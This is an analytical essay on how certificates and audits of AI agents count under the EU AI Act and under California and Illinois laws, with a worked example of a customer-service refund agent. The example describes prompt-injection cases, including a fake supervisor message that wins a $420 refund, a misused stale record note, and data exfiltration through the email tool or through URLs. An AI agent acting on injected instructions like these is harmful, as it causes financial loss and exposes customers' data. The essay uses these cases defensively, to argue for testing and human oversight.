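A supplier whose certified agent causes a loss may have to show its certificate to a regulator or a court, and how much the certificate helps depends on the law. In the EU, conformity with certain standards will create a legal presumption that a system meets the law's security requirement. In California, some AI audits count as evidence in a lawsuit, and Illinois can fine large developers that don't commission an audit. None of these laws makes a certificate or a clean audit a complete defence against a claim by someone who was harmed.

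### The EU's security duty

The EU's AI Act imposes its main product requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use in areas listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under one of the product laws in Annex I. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that issues refunds for a shop normally isn't, so its supplier doesn't need a conformity assessment under the Act.

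Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, for example by hiding instructions for an AI recruitment agent in a CV. The protections must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but the Article doesn't specify what share of attacks may succeed. A provider, meaning the company that markets the system under its own name, could therefore believe in good faith that it complies and still be found non-compliant by a regulator.

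A harmonised standard is meant to settle that argument in advance. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write one and reviews the result. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a system conforming to the standard meets the Act's requirements, though only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", as the Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* puts it. If the standard doesn't address a type of attack, the provider has to show by other means that its protection against that attack is adequate.

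In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission describes manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". But Adam Leon Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, calls this presumption of compliance rebuttable. If a recruitment agent met the standards but a regulator found it easy to hijack, the regulator could still try to prove that the agent breaches Article 15.

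A provider gets the presumption of conformity by meeting a cited standard, and can claim it without hiring a certifier. A certificate for AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create the presumption, because neither standard is harmonised under the Act. A provider that checks its own agent against a cited standard can therefore get the presumption, while a competitor whose agent withstood thousands of outside attacks under AIUC-1 has only a piece of evidence. Article 42 of the Act as adopted in 2024 does give legal weight to one kind of security certificate, which must come from an official EU cybersecurity scheme cited in the Official Journal.

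### What the missing standard means

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. These included having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). But the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, isn't due until January 2027.

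The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission reviews these standards after publication before deciding whether to cite them. So in December 2026, no provider can use prEN 18282 to claim the presumption for Article 15's cybersecurity duty. Smith expects citation to take months or even years after publication.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses in Annex III, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for the products in Annex I. If prEN 18282 appears on schedule, the Commission will have less than 11 months to review and cite it before the first of these dates.

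The duty would still apply if the deadline were missed. The provider of a recruitment agent would have to work from the wording of Article 15, choose its own tests and pass marks, and be ready to defend them. It could follow the published standard anyway, and a regulator might well find that persuasive, but the provider would still have to show that its measures were appropriate. Without a cited standard, a provider of biometric systems also loses the option of self-assessment.

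### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 of the Act decides who carries out the conformity assessment. Where it requires an outsider, this is a notified body, an assessor that a national authority has approved for the purpose. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, map the procedures for each kind of system. In simplified form, and leaving aside special rules for police and immigration authorities, they are:

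| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, without such standards | A notified body |
| Education, employment, critical infrastructure and the other Annex III uses | The provider |
| Medical devices, lifts and other products under Annex I, Section A | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law |
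| Vehicles and other products under Annex I, Section B | Nobody under the AI Act; later changes to the product laws will decide |

So a company can sell an agent that helps decide who gets a job even if no outsider has examined it. In that case, the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, is based on the company's own statement, which ISO/IEC would call a first-party declaration.

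A notified body that assesses a biometric system examines both the provider's quality management and the technical documentation. It later checks that the provider still follows its procedures, and it can retest the system. A provider that assesses itself has to examine its quality management only once. Jacobs and colleagues consider a single inspection inadequate for AI because it can't establish how a system will behave if the system keeps learning or its outputs are unpredictable. They want assessors to examine the organisation as well as the system and to keep monitoring both.

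The rules for products also have gaps. An AI system in a product is high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment, and that law may have been written before anyone thought of putting AI in the product. Custom-made software that informs life-or-death treatment decisions can belong to the highest risk class for medical devices and still fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements, because most custom-made devices don't need an outside assessment.

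Jacobs and colleagues also found that some product procedures examine the product but not the provider's quality management. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have made examining quality management compulsory, but it would also have removed the passage requiring the assessor to look at the AI system's own documentation. Some assessors could then have approved a system after examining only the organisation behind it. This criticism applies to the proposal, so a manufacturer needs to check the wording of Article 43 that the EU adopted in July.

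All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which supervises assessors and would have more work if the law required more outside assessment. They say the article doesn't necessarily reflect the body's views. Readers can check their description of the procedures against the legal texts, but their call for more surveillance is a judgement about how much reassurance is worth the expense.

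### Changes and monitoring after the sale

A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defined this in 2024 as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The rule applies even if the system stays with its current user.

If the provider of a recruitment agent replaces the underlying model, it doesn't need a new assessment as long as it planned for the new model and covered it in the original one. Otherwise, it needs a new assessment if the new model affects compliance, for example by making the agent easier to hijack. The provider has to test the agent to find that out, which means doing part of a new assessment before it knows whether the law requires one.

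Customers can trigger the rule too. Under Article 25, someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. A recruitment firm that rebuilds the agent to decide on promotions as well as rank applicants might then have to carry out the assessment itself.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and use what they learn to check whether the systems still comply. Monitoring can reveal problems that no pre-sale test would find, especially if many customers report the same one. But providers rely partly on what customers tell them, so they can miss changes that customers make themselves.

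A provider that complies fully can still face claims for damages. Jacobs and colleagues warn that the CE mark does not protect against product liability, and that passing an assessment often won't show that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant shows that a product broke a safety rule designed to prevent the damage in question, the court will presume that the product was defective. The directive does not include a matching presumption that a product which followed the rules was safe.

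The directive mainly protects individuals who suffer injury or damage to private property or data. A bank that loses money through a hijacked agent would have to rely on its contract or on national law, and the certificate's weight would depend on the contract terms or the judge.

### The American laws

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so states have taken different approaches. California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026, whose texts appear in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Illinois had already enacted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and went further by requiring an independent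 audit.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it regulates | Auditors that want official recognition | Auditors that check compliance with state AI rules | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million |
| Must an AI company have an audit? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Audit criteria | Standards that a state agency identifies, and methods the auditor proposes | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | The Act and the developer's own safety framework |
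| Effect of a good result in a lawsuit | Relevant evidence, not conclusive | None stated | None stated, and existing remedies remain |

SB 813 lets California recognise auditors as "independent verification organizations". A state agency must publish the criteria for recognition, on matters such as expertise and conflicts of interest, by 1 January 2028. A recognised auditor may charge the company it assesses a market rate but can't make the fee depend on the result. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in 2026, would have had a state commission publish minimum and advanced safety standards. Under the enacted law, each auditor instead proposes its own measures and methods when it applies, so two recognised auditors could test similar agents quite differently.

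Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California from 1 January 2029 without registering. Auditors can't assess their own work, and they must describe in their reports anything within the scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence. Readers would learn more from this than from many certificates. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version forbids this only while they are working on the audit, so they can still audit a company while hoping to work there later.

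Both California laws define a covered audit as one that checks controls needed to comply with state law. An AIUC-1 assessment checks controls against a private standard, so it probably falls outside the definition unless the auditor also offers it as proof of legal compliance. If it does fall outside, the registration rule won't apply to most of the assessments agent suppliers currently buy.

The Illinois audit is compulsory but covers few companies. It applies to developers that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A company that builds a refund agent on someone else's model doesn't need an audit. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably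 needs. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with sensitive passages removed.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, which include following a safety framework that the developer writes itself. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer assesses dangerous abilities and protects its models from theft, but the developer decides most of what it promises about each. Because Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer might advise promising less. Public criticism of a weak framework could lead the developer to promise more.

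The fine for skipping the audit is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit of a frontier developer costs $1 million or more, so a developer that cared only about money might do better to pay the first fine. A large company would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

The Illinois Act contains no provision protecting a developer from other claims if it passes an audit. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines under the Act, which gives private citizens no new right to sue but does not change their existing rights. A developer can comply with the Act by following a federal rule that the state has approved as equivalent, provided the rule also requires independent audits.

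The White House accord of September 2026 does not seem to qualify, because it is voluntary. The accord provides for an outside auditor, but if a signatory never appointed one, it would break a public promise, and that alone would not be illegal. The accord's value to outsiders therefore depends on whether signatories publish enough for anyone to notice a broken promise.

According to the AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court without shielding it completely. Only the liability shield in SB 813 failed, although the essay says the bill itself did.

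### Three versions of SB 813

The legal effect of passing a certification or audit shrank as SB 813 went through the California legislature. The March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI certified by a designated private body (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, certification would only have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The enacted law makes an audit under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

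An invented example shows why the difference matters. A certified agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss to other people. An extra approval step, which the standard doesn't require, would cost $30,000 a year and halve that chance, preventing $50,000 of expected losses. The step is worth taking for society, but the developer's own saving depends on how often victims can recover their money:

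| Effect of certification | Share of losses the developer pays | Saving from the extra step | Does it pay to add the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | 0% | $0 | No |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 50% (assumed) | $25,000 | No |
| Relevant evidence | 80% (assumed) | $40,000 | Yes |

The result in the middle row isn't inevitable, because the developer would still have a reason to add the step if victims could overturn the presumption more easily. Contracts and reputation can also give it a reason. But the stronger the protection, the less a developer gains from doing more than the standard requires.

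The enacted rule may not change much, because American courts have long treated industry practice as evidence of reasonable care without letting it decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to provide working radios that would have warned of a storm, even though most tugboat owners didn't provide them either.

### Should conformity have more legal weight?

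The best reason to give conformity more weight is that it would give companies certainty about what the law requires. A small company that sells a recruitment agent can't easily predict how a judge will view its defences after an attack, because almost any missing safeguard can look like an obvious mistake in hindsight. If the company knew in advance what it had to do, it could price its product sensibly and spend its money on security instead of legal advice. Without that certainty, companies may keep useful products off the market.

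Giving assessments legal weight can also reduce costs for everyone if regulators and customers accept the same assessment. SB 813 requires the state agency to let auditors reuse reports prepared for similar requirements, where practicable. Cyber Essentials had reached only a small share of eligible organisations by 2024, and a legal benefit would encourage more companies to get assessed.

The companies most likely to face claims have the most to gain from legal protection. If the assessment is easy to pass, protecting certified companies could attract suppliers of risky agents, much as TRUSTe's privacy seal attracted untrustworthy websites. People harmed by those agents would then be worse off than if the certificate had never existed. Legal protection also makes the content of the standard far more important. Careful suppliers can respond to an attack that a voluntary standard omits by adding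 their own safeguards and advertising them, but once liability depends on the standard, the omission may leave a victim without compensation.

This is a larger problem when private bodies write the standards. European standards organisations are private associations, and people have to buy prEN 18282 to read it. The companies that can afford to send experts to years of committee meetings are often the ones the rules will bind. The Commission, a public authority, must approve a standard before it has legal force, which is a real safeguard. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required access to four of them.

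American proposals can have fewer safeguards. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers whose approval gave developers immunity. AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay these certifiers. A developer could then have paid for immunity from claims by people who had no say in the standard or the choice of certifier.

Treating an audit as relevant evidence avoids most of these problems, though it gives companies less certainty. A court can give the audit more weight when its scope matches the failure. If an attacker hijacked an agent through its email tool, a recent audit in which testers attacked the same version through the same tool would be good evidence that the supplier took care, while an audit of the chat window would provide almost none. An automatic shield would protect the supplier equally in both cases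 unless the law tied it to the audit's scope.

The EU's presumption is easier to defend than immunity, because it applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, a regulator can rebut it, and it doesn't prevent victims from claiming damages. Its main weakness is that most providers will be able to rely on it after assessing their own systems. Regulators could compensate by testing a random sample of self-assessed systems, including some already in use.

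## One customer-service agent, certified and then audited

The example below follows one agent through certification and a deployment audit to show how the two differ. It builds on the hypothetical refund agent in AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board, adding a fictional retailer, a fictional supplier and made-up numbers.

### The certificate

A supplier sells an agent that handles shoppers' complaints by web chat. Schellman expects companies with several agents to start with the riskiest, such as the one with the most freedom to act or the most sensitive data, so the supplier submits its refund agent first. Schellman says an AIUC-1 assessment typically takes four to eight weeks. The supplier receives a certificate on 1 March.

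The certified configuration has an input filter and four tools, which let the agent look up an order, track a parcel, issue a refund of up to $50, and email the address on the order. Testers make 2,000 attempts to trick it into misusing these tools, and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.15%.

BSI also offers this certification, which its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises as helping organisations demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". But an agent reliable enough to hand out $50 may not be reliable enough to hand out $500.

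### Three changes

A retailer buys the agent in March. By the end of June, three things have changed:

- The retailer has added a customer-records tool, which lets the agent read past purchases and notes that staff have written about customers.
- The retailer has raised the refund limit to $500, because staff were spending too much time on larger refunds.
- The supplier has moved all its customers to a new version of the underlying model.

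AIUC lists each of these as a material change. The Financial Stability Board also warns, in final guidance published on 15 October 2026, that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). In the example, nobody reassesses the agent. The certificate is still valid for the configuration it describes, which the retailer no longer runs.

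### The audit

In October an auditor examines the 60,000 refunds that the agent logged from July to September. The auditor uses a short program to confirm that none exceeded $500, then picks 300 at random and compares each with the order, the conversation and the retailer's refund policy. A refund counts as unauthorised if the policy did not allow the agent to give it.

Three of the 300 are unauthorised, or 1%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which means roughly 120 to 1,730 of the quarter's refunds. The best single estimate is 600. The three refunds have different causes:

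- *$420.* A shopper pasted a fake message from a supervisor into the chat, and the agent accepted it as approval. Staff noticed this one when the shopper tried again.
- *$180.* The agent found a note in the customer's record that said "goodwill refund agreed". The note was two years old and concerned another order.
- *$35.* A shopper returned a jacket five days late. The agent misread the dates.

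The auditor could explain the $180 refund only because the log contained the text of the note. AIUC recommends keeping such records of what an agent retrieved, along with its tool calls, the permissions it used and what people approved.

### Why the two results are compatible

The certification test found no failures in 2,000 attempts, and the audit found three in 300 refunds. These results need not conflict, because the auditor did not repeat the test. If the same attacks on the same configuration had succeeded 1% of the time, the difference would need explaining, since a true rate of 0.15% would produce about three successes in 2,000 attempts and a rate of 1% would produce about 20.

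The testers sent only attacks, while most shoppers sent honest complaints. Of the three unauthorised refunds, only the $420 one resulted from an attack. A test using only attacks can't show how often the agent misreads a date in an honest complaint.

The two percentages also measure different quantities:

test result = successful attacks / attacks attempted

audit result = unauthorised refunds / refunds issued

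A failed attack usually produces no refund, so it doesn't appear in the auditor's sample. The shopper who got $420 may have been the only person who tried, or one of thousands. The auditor would need to count both failed and successful attempts in the chat logs to estimate how often attacks succeed.

If all 600 estimated unauthorised refunds came from attacks, and attacks succeeded at 0.15%, the highest rate compatible with the test, attackers would have had to make 400,000 attempts in three months, or nearly seven for every refund the agent issued. Even 120 unauthorised refunds would require 80,000 attempts. Unless the shop was attacked extraordinarily often, either most of the unauthorised refunds had other causes or the agent had become easier to trick.

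The system had also changed, and the effect on two of the refunds is clear without further testing. The original $50 cap would have blocked the $420 and $180 refunds, although the attacker might have requested $50 instead. Without the customer-records tool, the agent would not have read the old note.

The $35 refund is harder to explain because it was under the original cap and didn't involve the new tool. The supplier could run the same conversation 100 times on each model version. If the old version made the mistake twice and the new one made it 30 times, the new version would be the likely cause. The supplier can't make this comparison if the old version is no longer available.

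### Eight claims about the agent

| Claim | What the certificate supports | What the audit supports | What neither supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter exists | The certified configuration had one, switched on | The retailer's filter was on from July to September | It will stay on |
| The refund cap works | The software enforced a $50 cap during the assessment | No logged refund exceeded $500 | Refunds under the cap are correct |
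| It resists known attacks | None of 2,000 succeeded against the certified configuration | Nothing, because the auditor ran no attacks | The current configuration resists them |
| Permissions are minimal here | Nothing, because the assessor didn't know what this retailer needs | They are not: the agent can read every customer's record but needs only the current shopper's | Nobody will widen them further |
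| It worked last quarter | Nothing, because the assessment came earlier | Between about 97.1% and 99.8% of refunds were authorised | Every refund outside the sample was correct |
| Staff would notice a bad refund | The agent can log what it does | Staff had noticed one of the three | Staff would notice a new kind of fraud |
| A new attack will fail | Weak evidence, from its resistance to older attacks | Nothing about whether it fails, but a single refund can cost at most $500 | It will fail |
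| The remaining risk is acceptable | The agent met AIUC-1's requirements | An estimate of how many refunds go wrong | The retailer should accept that number |

The most important gap is in the row on known attacks. Nobody has tested the agent's current configuration against attacks, but a manager with both a certificate and an audit could easily assume that one covers whatever the other leaves out. The retailer can close this gap by asking the supplier or an outside tester to repeat the 2,000 attacks on the current configuration and add new ones that use the customer-records tool.

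One of the new attacks should exploit the email tool. The agent can send email only to the address on an order, but an attacker can put their own address on an order by buying something cheap, then ask for another customer's details. With the original four tools, the agent had no customer records to send. Limiting the records tool to the current shopper's file would stop this attack whatever the model does.

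### What the retailer should decide

The retailer can accept from the certificate that the supplier has a testing programme and that the product keeps logs and can restrict tools and cap refunds. Repeating the certifier's checks would waste money. The retailer can check the most important settings in an afternoon, for example by requesting a $501 refund on a test order and confirming that the payment software refuses it.

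The retailer has to check for itself what the agent can read, who can change the limit, whether anyone reads the alerts and how the new model behaves. It must also decide whether 1% is tolerable. A shop that makes $40 on each sale may accept losing a few dollars on refunds to avoid arguments with customers, but it may not accept losing $420 to a fraudster.

The $500 limit is the easiest thing to reconsider. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Financial Stability Board's final guidance tells financial firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The retailer isn't a bank, but it could likewise require an employee to approve every refund above $50.

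If 12,000 of the quarter's refunds were above $50 and an employee needed two minutes to check each one, the checks would take 400 hours and cost $12,000 at $30 an hour. Two of the 300 sampled refunds were unauthorised and above $50, which suggests about 400 such refunds in the quarter. At an average of $300, they would have cost the retailer $120,000.

The estimate is rough because it depends on two refunds. The 95% interval for the number of bad refunds runs from about 50 to 1,430, or from $15,000 to $430,000 if the $300 average is right. Even at the low end, approval would narrowly pay for itself if employees caught nearly all the bad refunds, but honest shoppers would wait longer for their money. On these figures, I expect most retailers would choose approval, at least until someone has tested the new configuration.

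AIUC suggests that an assurance record should say whether a system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment. "Conditionally approved" fits this agent. The conditions would be employee approval above $50, a records tool that opens only the current shopper's file, and a new round of attack tests by a fixed date.

### What the audit could have missed

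The auditor looked only at refunds that the agent issued and logged, so the audit would miss cases where the agent wrongly refused a refund or emailed a customer's details to a stranger. Finding these failures would take separate samples of refused requests and sent emails.

If one gang obtained 20 of the 60,000 refunds, the random sample of 300 had only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The auditor would be more likely to find the gang by searching all the refunds for payment cards that appear unusually often.

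The result also depends on the auditor's judgement. Suppose two more refunds were borderline, perhaps because the policy allows exceptions for "loyal customers" without defining them. Counting them as unauthorised would raise the total to five and change the interval to about 0.5% to 3.8%. The auditor should report the borderline cases separately, and the retailer should fix the policy, since the agent has to interpret the same vague wording.

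If the auditor checked a larger sample of 1,500 refunds and found 15 unauthorised, the interval would narrow to about 0.6% to 1.6%. At ten minutes per refund, this would take 250 hours instead of 50. The extra work is hardly worthwhile if the retailer would require approval for refunds above $50 anyway.

If the auditor takes six weeks to report, the agent will issue about 28,000 more refunds in that time. If 1% are unauthorised, that is about 280 refunds. Dorvelon, another respondent to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, calls this kind of gap between paperwork and live operation "documentary assurance lag".

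### What should reopen the decision

If this agent gets a new model version, it needs new attack tests and a new sample of honest complaints. If it gets a new tool, it needs to be tested against attacks that combine that tool with its other tools. A higher limit requires only a new loss calculation. A change in the refund policy matters even if the software stays the same, because refunds that the old policy allowed may now be unauthorised.

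The retailer also needs a way to detect problems that don't come from a known change. It could check 100 random refunds each month and reopen the decision if four or more are unauthorised. If the true rate of unauthorised refunds stayed at 1%, this would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, the check would detect the rise in the first month about 74% of the time. The check would usually miss a rise to 2% for several months, so a retailer that cares about such a small change needs a larger sample.

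### If the agent can only draft replies

Suppose instead that the agent has no refund or email tool. It reads the complaint and drafts a reply, and an employee decides whether to send it and whether to give a refund. The same model would have the same weakness for fake messages from supervisors, but that weakness would matter much less. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, likewise treats access and controls as important alongside the model's capability.

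The damage is also easier to prevent. According to Foveal Risk Advisory, which also responded to the consultation, the Financial Stability Board recognised in its draft that an unauthorised action by an agent can be difficult or impossible to remedy. An employee can quickly delete a bad draft, but a retailer may never recover $420 from a fraudster. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the Board's final guidance ties the intensity of human oversight to factors including the importance and risk of each use and the system's autonomy.

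The retailer can therefore rely more on the certificate and do a shorter local check to confirm that the agent can't act. Even without an email tool, for example, an agent that can open web pages could send data out by including it in the address of a page it requests. The retailer should also limit which customer records the agent can read, because a draft might include another customer's details and an employee might not notice.

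The employees who review the drafts are now the most important control, so an audit should concentrate on how carefully they read. If two people review 60,000 drafts in a quarter with 65 working days, each has about a minute per draft. An auditor could mix 50 faulty drafts into their work, block those drafts from reaching customers, and count how many the employees catch.

Suppose 600 of the quarter's real drafts recommend an unauthorised refund. The retailer would issue 24 of those refunds if employees catch 96% of them, and 360 if employees catch only 40%. In the second case, the employees approve most of what the agent recommends, and the retailer should examine the agent almost as thoroughly as one that issues refunds by itself.
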